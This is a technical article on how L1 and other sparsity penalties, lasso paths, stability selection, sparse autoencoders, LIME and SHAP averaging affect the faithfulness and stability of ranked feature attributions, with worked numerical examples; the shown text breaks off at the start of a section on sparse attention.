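# Sparsity Penalties and the Faithfulness of Ranked Feature Attributions

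## Sparsity penalties, ranked attributions and faithfulness

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much one input variable, word or internal unit contributed to a model's output. Sorting the attributions gives a ranking, and people usually read only its top few entries. The attributions can be the fitted coefficients in a linear regression, or scores for thousands of learned units in a large language model. Many of the models that people find easiest to read this way were trained with a sparsity penalty, a term in the training loss that favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients or few active units. The penalty keeps the list short, but it also changes the attributions that determine the ranking.

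Suppose a lender's credit model comes with a list of the three variables it relies on most: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, and length of credit history. A rejected applicant gets a letter naming income as the main reason. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, work through such a case using SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input variables by a rule from cooperative game theory. Income and the debt ratio are strongly correlated in lending data, typically at 0.7 to 0.85. If the lender trains the same model twenty times on the same data, changing only the random seed, income can rank first in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the rest. Whether the list is believable depends on what it is supposed to describe.

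### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model represents or computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized research on explanations for often conflating the two. They worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge has no reason to distrust it.

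They also invented a system to show how far the two properties can differ. It highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Although the highlights are random, people would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go along with correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as evidence of faithfulness. They argue that anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model.

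Better evidence comes from cases where the experimenter knows in advance what the model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) constructed such cases in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* after noticing how badly the standard methods disagreed. When applied to one sentence and a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and another put it in the middle. To find out which methods to trust, they added artificial words to copies of some training texts and had those words determine the label. A model trained on the mixture then scored close to 100% on a test set where only the artificial words predicted the label, while a model trained on the original texts scored 50%. The first model must be using the artificial words, so a faithful ranking has to put them at the top.

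When a single word was planted in short film reviews, ranking BERT's input words by gradient size (how steeply the output changes as a word's internal vector changes) put the planted word first in 99% of cases. A common variant, which multiplies the gradient by the vector, did so in only 29%. For an LSTM, an older type of network, the same variant put the planted word first in 100% of cases. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and measure it for particular models, tasks and regions of input.

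The planted words also provide a test that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any check of an explanation, and cites an earlier finding that some methods produce the same output after an experimenter has randomised the model's weights, so their output cannot be about the model. Users of sparse models often regard them as interpretable by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg answer that this claim should be verified like any other.

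A ranking may be faithful to what a model represents, meaning the information its internal state carries, or to how the model computes a particular output. For example, a network reading a French recipe could clearly represent that the text is French, while its prediction of the next word, a numeral, hardly depends on that information. "French" would then belong near the top of a ranking of what the model represents and near the bottom of a ranking of what affects the output. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, uses reconstruction error and the number of active units to assess representation, and the effects of deliberately editing a unit to assess computation. Good scores on the representation measures do not imply good scores on the computation measure.

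Stability is the degree to which a ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model or resamples the data. Measuring it requires a way to compare two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the positions in the two lists instead of on the attributions. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. If two lists of three variables differ only by a swap of the top two, Spearman's coefficient is 0.5 and Kendall's is 0.33.

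In a long list, the same swap barely changes Spearman's coefficient. With 47 variables, exchanging the top two leaves it above 0.999, even though a different variable now ranks first. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares 190 pairs of training runs on 47 variables. Over the whole ranking, a linear model was the most stable, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.917, against 0.76 to 0.79 for ensembles of decision trees, whose many near-zero variables changed order at the bottom. For the top five variables, the study used Jaccard similarity, the number of variables that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. By this measure the tree ensembles were the most stable, at 0.80 and 0.76. A neural network scored only 0.38, so two of its runs typically shared two or three of their top five variables. Similarity over the top few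 variables is therefore the more useful measure for people who read only the top of a list.

Switching attribution methods can change the ranking as much as retraining the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline input against which a method measures each contribution.

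Stability and faithfulness can also conflict. When two variables carry nearly the same information, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another, about equally accurate, that relies more on the second. Any ranking that puts the two variables in the same order for both models is wrong about one of them. A ranking can be both stable and faithful only if it leaves the pair unordered, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues use this argument to prove that no ranking of collinear variables is faithful, stable and complete at once, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy averages the attributions over 25 or more trained models and reports ties. The resulting list is more stable, but it describes the collection of models, and the lender uses only one.

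### What an L1 penalty does to a list

Training with a sparsity penalty minimises a sum:

total loss = error + λ × penalty

The error measures how badly the model fits its data or reconstructs some internal state. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the error can rise in exchange for a smaller penalty. The most common penalty is L1, the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients. The lasso is linear regression with squared error and an L1 penalty on the coefficients.

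Tibshirani and Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, give the solution for the case in which the variables are uncorrelated and on the same scale. The problem then falls apart into one small problem per variable. Write b for the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give and a for the coefficient under the penalty. The task is to choose the a that minimises

½(b − a)² + λ|a|

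Suppose b is positive. A negative a would only add to both terms, so a must be zero or more. For positive a the slope of the expression is a − b + λ, which equals zero at a = b − λ. If b is larger than λ, that is the minimum. If b is λ or smaller, the expression rises as soon as a leaves zero, so the best choice is a = 0. Negative b gives the mirror image. In one formula:

a = sign(b) · max(|b| − λ, 0)

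Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount and sets to zero any that would cross zero. The following example applies it to three coefficients with λ = 1.

| Least-squares coefficient | After the L1 penalty | Share of total before | Share of total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 60% | 91% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 24% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 16% | 0% |

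The penalty preserves the order of the variables but changes their relative sizes. The ratio of the first variable to the second rises from 2.5 to 10, and the third variable, which was two-thirds the size of the second before the penalty, drops off the list. How many variables drop off depends on λ. At λ = 0.7 all three would remain, and at λ = 1.3 only the largest would.

The rule shrinks every coefficient by the same amount, so it can produce ties at zero but can never make a smaller coefficient overtake a larger one. For a single set of coefficients, a sparsity penalty therefore changes the order only if one of the assumptions fails. The variables may be correlated, so that the amount subtracted from each coefficient depends on the others, they may be on unequal scales, or they may compete for a limited number of places.

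Scale is the easiest of these to overlook. A variable recorded in units that make its numbers small needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, and the L1 penalty grows with the size of the coefficient. Suppose the column for the first variable above has 0.4 times the standard length and the column for the second has twice the standard length. The penalty then reduces the first variable's contribution to the prediction by 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the second's by 1/2 = 0.5. The contributions fall from 3.0 and 1.2 to 0.5 and 0.7, so the choice of units has reversed their order. For this reason, analysts usually standardise their variables before fitting a lasso.

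### Limits on the number of units

The L0 of a solution is its number of non-zero coefficients. An L0 penalty adds λ to the objective for each variable kept, whatever the size of its coefficient. Dropping a variable instead adds ½b², so the best choice is to keep it, unshrunk, whenever |b| exceeds √(2λ). With λ = 0.5 that threshold is 1, and the coefficients 3.0, 1.2 and 0.8 become 3.0, 1.2 and 0. The third variable is still dropped, but the ratio of the other two stays at 2.5.

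L1 penalties dominate in practice because L0 is hard to optimise. Finding the best subset of variables becomes intractable as their number grows, whereas the lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Tibshirani and Wasserman argue that even if the best subset were easy to compute, it might not be the better statistical choice, since it does well only when the signal is very strong relative to the noise. In neural networks, L0 is hard to optimise because it is a count, which has no useful gradient for training.

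Some activation functions limit the number of active units directly. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies one such limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more units than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each unit its own learned threshold, leaves activations above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero.

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't have the L1 penalty's built-in pull towards smaller activations, but they affect the ranking in other ways. Under TopK and BatchTopK, a unit appears only if its activation is large enough compared with the others, so its absence may reflect what else was in the text. Under JumpReLU, two units with equal inputs can differ in whether they appear, because their thresholds differ.

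### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a language model is one coordinate of the network's activation, the vector it computes at a given layer. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is a problem for ranking neurons, even though they are the natural candidates. The leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

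*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in small networks that had to pass many features through a few dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the network gave the two most important ones their own directions, at right angles to each other, and did not represent the others. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them than it had dimensions, with some interference between them.

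The interference is easy to calculate. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the unit-length directions of the features and x₁, x₂ and so on their strengths. Reading the activation along direction i gives

xᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

If five features share a plane at equal angles, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31. An absent feature then reads as 0.31 whenever one of its neighbours is active at strength 1. This interference is tolerable when features are rarely active, because most of the other strengths are zero at any given moment.

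A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the separate directions. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each learned unit, with its direction, is a latent. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design in three lines:

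- Encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The encoder computes one activation for each latent, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the decoder sums these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. As before, the loss is error plus λ times a penalty, but the error is now reconstruction error instead of prediction error. The columns must have a fixed length, normally one. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For Gemma-7B, an open language model from Google, the team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents.

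Take a centred activation x and one active latent whose direction d doesn't overlap with that of any other active latent. As a function of the latent's activation a, the loss is a² − 2a(d · x) + λa plus a constant. Its minimum is at a = d · x − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. This is soft thresholding again, with λ/2 subtracted instead of λ because this loss lacks the factor of one half. An SAE with an L1 penalty therefore underestimates its latents' activations, an effect known as shrinkage, and the underestimate is proportionally largest for weakly active latents.

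Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage in real SAEs and found that it grew with λ. Their alternative, the Gated SAE, uses one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their strength, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. This removed the shrinkage, and Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction. Raters who did not know which type of SAE a latent came from gave the two types nearly the same interpretability scores, with a mean difference of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2. A check of plausibility alone could therefore easily have missed the shrinkage, even though it was plain in the reconstructions.

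### Ways to rank latents

The simplest way to rank latents is by their average activation over a set of texts. This stays close to what the model represents, at least as far as the SAE has captured it. Unlike in the regression example, however, averaging means that the penalty can reverse a ranking without changing the order of the latents on any single input. Suppose one latent has an activation of 1.2 on every input and another has an activation of 3.0 on a quarter of them. Their averages are 1.2 and 0.75. If the penalty subtracts 1 from every non-zero activation, the averages become 0.2 and 0.5, and the rarer, stronger latent now ranks first.

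To find the latents behind a particular ability or topic, researchers often take two sets of texts, one with the property and one without it, and rank the latents by how much more active they are on the first set. This correctly filters out latents that are active everywhere. But the method cannot separate the intended difference between the sets from other differences, such as vocabulary or length, so the meaning of the ranking depends on how well the texts match in other respects.

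Unlike either of these rankings, ablation measures a latent's effect on the model's output. The researcher removes or replaces one latent, runs the rest of the model and measures the change, for example in the gap between the model's scores for a right and a wrong next word. A very active latent that later layers don't use will rank low. Ablation requires one run of the model per latent, which is a lot of computation for 131,000 latents. A faster estimate multiplies the latent's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Zhao recommends this only for drawing up a shortlist, because the estimate holds for small changes and removing a latent may be a large one.

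Redundancy is a problem even for exact ablation. If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing and both land near the bottom of the ranking. A complete account would have to try every combination, and for n units that means 2ⁿ runs, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out. They test the order as a whole. Keep the top k units, replace all the others with the values they take on a contrasting input, and record the gap between the right and the wrong answer. Then compute

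faithfulness of the top k = (gap with top k kept − gap with none kept) / (gap with all kept − gap with none kept)

If the gap is 4 with every unit in place, 0 with none and 3 with only the top twenty, those twenty score 0.75. The score can exceed 1 because some of the omitted units may have counted against the right answer. When the units are SAE latents, the ranking also includes, as a separate item, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

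Arora and colleagues also learn the order itself by training on this kind of replacement. They draw a new k at random at every step, so the same order has to work for short and long lists, and they need no sparsity penalty. On a public benchmark for locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, their method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve as k grows. A random order scores about 0.25, because the curve has to reach 1 once every unit is back in place.

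## Lasso regression with correlated variables

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is still a standard way to select a short list of variables in a regression. When the variables are uncorrelated and on equal scales, its L1 penalty shortens the list without changing the order of the variables that remain. But most real datasets contain correlated variables, and then a variable's coefficient depends on which others are in the model.

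Analysts commonly rank variables with a lasso in two ways. They can fix λ and sort the variables by the absolute size of their coefficients, or start with λ so high that every coefficient is zero, lower it gradually and note the order in which the variables enter. The solutions for all values of λ make up the lasso path. Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, describes the expectation behind ranking by order of entry, which is that an important variable should get a non-zero coefficient early, while the penalty is still heavy.

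Least angle regression computes the whole lasso path if it is modified so that a variable leaves the model when its coefficient returns to zero. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) set out the steps in *S-LIME*. All coefficients start at zero, so the residual, the part of the outcome that the model has not yet explained, is initially the outcome itself. The variable most correlated with the residual enters first, and its coefficient grows until another variable is equally correlated with what remains. That variable then enters too, and the coefficients move together until another variable's correlation matches theirs. Entry therefore depends on correlation with the current residual, and an L1 penalty leaves some residual even when all the right variables are already in the model.

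### An irrelevant variable that enters first

This leftover residual can be enough to put an irrelevant variable at the top of the list. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with variance 1, and let the outcome be y = x₁ + x₂, without noise. Let x₃ = 0.6(x₁ + x₂) plus independent noise of variance 0.28, so that x₃ also has variance 1. Anyone who knows x₁ and x₂ can predict y perfectly, so x₃ adds nothing. With unlimited data, the lasso minimises

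½ E(y − a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ − a₃x₃)² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃|)

where E stands for the average over the population.

The covariance with y is 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 1.2 for x₃. So x₃ enters first, at λ = 1.2, and its coefficient is then 1.2 − λ. The covariance of x₁ with the residual is 1 − 0.6(1.2 − λ), or 0.28 + 0.6λ. It equals λ at λ = 0.7, which is where x₁ and, by symmetry, x₂ enter. Below that point all three variables are in the model, and the coefficients have to satisfy

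1 − a₁ − 0.6a₃ = λ

1.2 − 0.6a₁ − 0.6a₂ − a₃ = λ

with a₁ = a₂. The solution is a₃ = 0.714λ and a₁ = a₂ = 1 − 1.429λ.

| λ | Coefficient of x₃ (irrelevant) | Coefficients of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The irrelevant variable ranks first until λ falls to about 0.47, and it remains in the ranking for every λ above zero. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

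Under a heavy penalty, lasso selects x₃ first because x₃ can replace x₁ and x₂ with a smaller total coefficient. One unit of x₃ contributes 0.6 units of x₁ and 0.6 units of x₂. Using x₁ and x₂ directly would incur a penalty of 1.2λ, while using x₃ incurs λ, and when λ is large this difference outweighs the error from the noise in x₃. If the weights in x₃ were 0.4 instead of 0.6, with more noise to keep its variance at 1, one unit of x₃ would replace only 0.8 units of x₁ and x₂ combined. Then x₁ and x₂ would enter first, at λ = 1, with coefficients of 1 − λ. The residual would be λ(x₁ + x₂), whose covariance with x₃ is 0.8λ. Since this stays below λ as the penalty decreases, x₃ would never enter.

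The general rule is the irrepresentable condition, from a 2006 paper by Peng Zhao and Bin Yu. It uses the coefficients from regressing an irrelevant variable on the relevant ones, with a coefficient's sign flipped if that relevant variable's true effect is negative. The absolute value of their sum has to be below 1 for every irrelevant variable. Here the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) point out in *A Stable Lasso* that when an irrelevant variable is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may be unable to tell them apart at any sample size or any λ. An analyst can't check the condition directly without knowing which variables are relevant.

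Whether the ranking is wrong depends on how someone interprets it. On its own, x₃ explains 72% of the variance of y and x₁ only 50%, so x₃ is the right choice for a model with one variable. The coefficients at λ = 0.5 also describe the fitted model correctly, since that model puts the most weight on x₃. But the ranking is wrong about how y is generated. Retraining the model or resampling the data would not reveal this mistake, because x₃ will rank first in every large sample.

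### Stability selection and vote splitting

In samples of ordinary size, the list of variables the lasso selects can also change from one sample to the next. Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in 2010, uses this variation. The analyst draws many random halves of the data, runs the lasso on each, and records the proportion of runs in which each variable gets a non-zero coefficient. This proportion is the variable's attribution, and the analyst keeps the variables whose proportions exceed some threshold.

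The method comes with a guarantee about false selections. If the lasso selects q out of p variables on average and the threshold t is above one half, Sankaran gives the bound

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2t − 1)p)

provided that the selection procedure is reasonably well behaved. With 1,000 variables, 20 selections on average and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 0.5. It limits how many irrelevant variables get in but not how many important ones stay out, and correlated variables make the latter a real problem.

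*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) studies data in which an important variable is missing but several noisy copies of it are present. Once one copy enters the lasso path, the others lose most of their correlation with the residual, because the model has already explained most of what they could explain. When the lasso is run on repeated half-samples of the data, it therefore tends to select one copy each time, by chance. Over 100 runs, two equally good copies might be selected 50 times each, and a weaker variable with no copies might be selected all 100 times. Any threshold above one half would then keep only the weaker variable, a problem statisticians call vote splitting.

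In one simulation, Faletto and Bien used 200 observations of 100 variables: ten copies of Z, each correlated with it at 0.9, ten independent variables with weaker effects, and 80 noise variables. The copies had lower selection proportions than many of the weak variables, even though any single copy would have predicted better than any weak variable. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, models built from the stability-selection ranking predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes.

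They also work out when a noisy copy of Z should rank above a directly observed variable. In a one-variable model, the copy predicts better than a directly observed variable with coefficient β if Z's coefficient exceeds β times √(1 + s²), where s² is the variance of the copy's noise and Z has variance 1. For a copy that correlates at 0.9 with Z, the factor is 1.11, so the selection proportions can give the wrong order even when Z is only slightly more important than the other variable. The proportions correctly measure how often the lasso picks each variable, but that frequency is a poor measure of how much a signal matters when several variables carry it.

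### Remedies and their costs

Faletto and Bien propose counting votes for groups of variables. In their method, cluster stability selection, a cluster of correlated variables gets a vote whenever the lasso selects at least one member. In the example with counts of 50, 50 and 100, the two copies together would get about 100 votes. Later regressions replace each cluster with a weighted average of its members, and the best weights are inversely proportional to each member's noise variance. However, somebody has to supply the clusters, either from knowledge of the field or from a clustering algorithm, and the result ranks clusters instead of variables. The guarantee on false selections still holds for any grouping, so it does not protect against bad clusters.

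The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2005, adds a second penalty on the squared coefficients. Splitting a coefficient of 1 evenly between two near-copies leaves the L1 penalty unchanged but halves the squared penalty, from 1 to ¼ + ¼. Near-copies therefore tend to share the weight and stay on the list together, but the list gets longer and irrelevant variables can also receive weight. Adding a squared penalty of 0.2(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) to the example with x₃ doesn't change the fact that x₃ enters first at λ = 1.2, because a squared penalty has no slope at zero. Even when λ falls to zero, x₃ keeps a coefficient of 0.39, compared with 0.55 for x₁ and x₂, whereas the plain lasso would have removed x₃ by then.

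Nouraie and colleagues instead adjust the lasso's penalties before fitting so that it favours some correlated variables over others. Their Stable Lasso ranks all the variables with a screening method that accounts for correlations, then multiplies the penalty on the variable ranked r by 1 − 1/r. The top variable has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90% of it. The optimisation is as fast as for an ordinary lasso, and users don't have to define clusters.

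A test comparing the ordinary lasso with the Stable Lasso on real data used 60 mice and 22,575 genes, with the level of an enzyme as the outcome. On the stability scale, 1 means that every random half of the data leads to the same selection, and 0 is about what random selection would give. The ordinary lasso reached at most 0.054, and the Stable Lasso reached 0.85. The Stable Lasso selected two genes, one in 100% of the runs and the other in 88%, and earlier studies had reported both.

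Part of this gain comes from the design of the test. The team computed the weights once from the full dataset and reused them in every half, so resampling could not reveal any instability in the initial ranking. They acknowledge that bad weights can stabilise the selection of irrelevant variables. Something similar happened in one of their simulations, where a variant that took its weights from an ordinary lasso was the most stable method but very poor at finding the relevant variables. In the example with x₃, an initial ranking by correlation with y would put x₃ first and exempt it from the penalty. It would then be the only variable in the model, with a coefficient of 1.2, until λ fell to 0.56.

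### Local explanations with LIME

Some methods that explain other models also use the lasso. LIME, a popular method from 2016, explains a single prediction of a model whose workings are hidden. It runs the model on many perturbed versions of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, giving more weight to versions close to the original. To keep the explanation short, LIME can select the first K variables on the lasso path and then refit their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

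Because the perturbations are random, two runs on the same model and input can produce different explanations. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 perturbations per run to explain a random forest's prediction. Only three variables were in the top five every time. They found much larger differences with a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of patient records, where LIME had 600 inputs to choose from. For one patient, two runs agreed on the most important input only 37% of the time.

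They traced part of the problem to the lasso itself. In a toy example, they used three independent variables with true coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.7 and no noise in the outcome. With 1,000 observations, the variable with coefficient 0.7 entered before the one with 0.75 in roughly 20% of runs. Correlation between the variables did not cause this. The two coefficients differ by only 0.05, and at this sample size, chance alone shifts the difference between their sample covariances by roughly that much. The residual also still contains most of the other effects this early in the path, which adds to the noise.

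Sampling noise is easier to deal with here than in ordinary regression, because LIME can always query the model again. The modified method, S-LIME, tests at each step whether the leading candidate would probably stay ahead in a fresh set of perturbations. If the test is inconclusive, it increases the number of perturbations from n to

n′ = n × (required z-score / observed z-score)²

and starts again. With 1,000 perturbations, an observed score of 0.8 and a required score of 1.645, it would need about 4,200. On the sepsis example, S-LIME agreed on the top input in every pair of runs. The cost is more queries, up to 100,000 per explanation in that experiment. If two variables matter equally, no number of queries will settle their order, so the method needs a cap.

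S-LIME makes an explanation reproducible but not necessarily faithful. Suppose the hidden model computes x₁ + x₂ and ignores x₃, and the perturbed inputs keep the correlations from the earlier example. With K = 1, LIME will select x₃ as the only explanation for the prediction. With K = 2, it will add x₁ or x₂, and the refit will give coefficients of 0.94 for x₃ and 0.44 for the other variable. The refit reduces the coefficient of x₃ to zero only when K = 3. More perturbations would make the error more consistent, because they make it easier to distinguish x₃'s covariance with the output, which is 1.2, from the covariance of 1 for x₁ and x₂. Perturbing each variable independently would avoid this particular error, because x₃ would no longer be correlated with the model's output. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few variables may be a poor approximation of a network like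 the one for sepsis.

### The Attribution Impossibility

LIME's instability comes from random perturbations around one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues consider changes in the model itself. Their impossibility result depends on three requirements for a ranking and one assumption about the models. In the definitions, j and k are two variables from a correlated group, and each model f assigns an attribution to every variable.

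- **Faithful:** if f gives j a larger attribution than k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one of any two variables above the other, with no ties.
- **Opposite orders:** for any such pair j and k, some model f gives j the larger attribution and another model f′ gives k the larger one.

The proof gives the earlier argument about redundant variables in detail. A complete ranking must place either j or k above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep that order for both f and f′, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

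The result depends mainly on the assumption about opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If two variables play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model produces another model that is equally accurate and ranks them in the opposite order. Training must also be able to reach both models, which requires some randomness. XGBoost, a program for fitting ensembles of decision trees, gave the same ranking for all 50 random seeds once the team switched off its random sampling of rows and columns. They say the result can be avoided with uncorrelated variables, a deterministic procedure that yields a single model, or a training algorithm with a built-in preference for some variables.

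With more observations than variables and no exact duplicates among the variables, an ordinary lasso has a unique solution for a given dataset and λ, so changing the random seed does not change the result. Opposite rankings can arise only from different data, as in stability selection.

The definition of faithfulness is also narrower than the usual one. It requires a ranking to agree with the attributions, and assumes that the attributions are correct. Bastings and colleagues planted words that certain gradient scores for BERT usually failed to rank first. A list sorted by those scores would still count as faithful.

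Even so, the result helps separate instability from unfaithfulness. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", correlate at 0.98. Across 50 XGBoost models, the less common order of these two features appeared 48% of the time, although published studies had reported an order from a single model. Caraker and colleagues note that each ranking correctly reflects its own model. The mistake is to treat it as a finding about the disease. Similarly, a lender's letter that gives income as the main reason for a rejection may be right about the model that made the decision, even if a retrained model would have led to a different letter.

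The ranking of two highly correlated variables is unstable only if they are also about equally important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, the team found three correlated pairs of variables and no unstable rankings. In their synthetic credit data, income and the debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.99, but the less common order appeared in only 2 of 25 models (8%), compared with about half in their introductory example. It is unclear from their experiments how large a difference in importance makes a ranking stable. For two variables that correlate at 0.9 and have true effects differing by 0.2, the reversal rate was 48% in one set of simulations and zero in a finer-grained follow-up.

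### Whether the lasso keeps only one correlated variable

Besides the impossibility result, Caraker and colleagues estimate how unevenly a single model can split attribution between two correlated variables, measured as the favoured variable's attribution divided by the other's. For the lasso, they argue that this ratio is infinite at any correlation above zero because the L1 penalty keeps exactly one variable from each correlated group and sets the rest to zero. They did not test this experimentally.

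A simple case shows that it can't hold in general. Let y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, exchanging the two coefficients leaves the loss unchanged. If the best solution had unequal coefficients, the exchanged version would be just as good, and the average of the two would be better than either, because the loss is strictly convex. The coefficients must therefore be equal, and they come out as

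a₁ = a₂ = 1 − λ/(1 + ρ)

for any λ below 1 + ρ. Both variables enter at the same moment, and the ratio is 1. Only at ρ = 1, when the variables are identical, does the lasso have no reason to prefer an even split to any other.

With limited data, one variable does get ahead. Suppose the sample covariances with y are c₁ and c₂, with c₁ slightly larger, and the sample correlation between the two variables is r. Then x₁ enters at λ = c₁ and has the model to itself until λ has fallen by

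(c₁ − c₂) / (1 − r)

Suppose two predictors, x₁ and x₂, have covariances of 1.91 and 1.89 with the response and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For λ between 1.91 and 1.71, only x₁ is in the model, so the ratio of x₁'s coefficient to x₂'s is infinite. At λ = 1 the coefficients are 0.57 and 0.37, a ratio of about 1.5. Without a penalty they are 1.1 and 0.9, a ratio of about 1.2.

For n observations and a correlation of r, the typical width of this range (one standard deviation) is √(2/(n(1 − r))) times the standard deviation of the noise in y. With 200 observations and noise of variance 1, it is about 0.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 1 at a correlation of 0.99. With 20,000 observations and a correlation of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.03. An infinite ratio is therefore realistic for near-copies in small samples under a heavy penalty, but not for moderately correlated variables in large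 samples.

Faletto and Bien prove something close to the "exactly one" claim, but under tighter conditions. They write that many earlier papers had observed, but not proved, the lasso's tendency to choose one variable from a correlated cluster. Their theorem assumes two noisy copies of Z that become less noisy as the sample grows, and a third variable that is almost as important as Z. With a probability that approaches 1, the first two variables to enter are one of the copies and the third variable. The other copy may still enter later. They also note that the result fails if Z is much more important than the third variable, and that the number of variables the lasso selects depends on λ. The impossibility theorem does not use the infinite ratio, so these limits do not affect it.

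### Averaging over models with DASH

Caraker and colleagues call their averaging remedy DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It computes each variable's average absolute SHAP value in each of M independently trained models, then averages these values over the models. DASH reports a difference between two variables only if it passes a statistical test, and otherwise counts the pair as tied.

In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, the order of two variables from the same correlated group reversed in 16% to 19% of cases for single models and in 3% to 4% for DASH with 25 models. Resampling the data used to compute SHAP values for one model made no difference, because the disagreement is between models. An alternative that ranks two variables only when their confidence intervals don't overlap had even fewer reversals, but it left almost half of the pairs unranked.

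The number of models needed, M, depends on the pair. To keep the chance of a reversal at or below 5%, M must be at least 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions and σ is its standard deviation across models. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M must be around 120. With 25 models, the averaged order of that pair still reversed 30% of the time. The test becomes more sensitive as M grows, so a reported tie may mean only that the analyst trained too few models to detect a difference.

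For debugging a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values next to the DASH ranking, with a warning that retraining may change the order of correlated variables.

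## Word rankings from sparse attention and extracted rationales

The lasso selects variables once for a whole dataset. In a text classifier, the important words differ from one text to the next, so the model needs a new selection for every input. Two designs build this selection into the model. Sparse attention gives most positions in a text a weight of exactly zero. Rationale extraction uses one network to pick a few words and another to classify the text from those words alone. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) liken both designs to the lasso because in all three the model itself makes the selection, with no separate step afterwards.

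### From scores to attention weights

In the simplest attention classifiers, an encoder turns a text into a sequence of internal states, one vector for each word. An attention layer gives each state a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the states, each multiplied by its weight. The rest of the model takes this weighted sum as input. Sorting the words by the weights at their positions gives a ranking.

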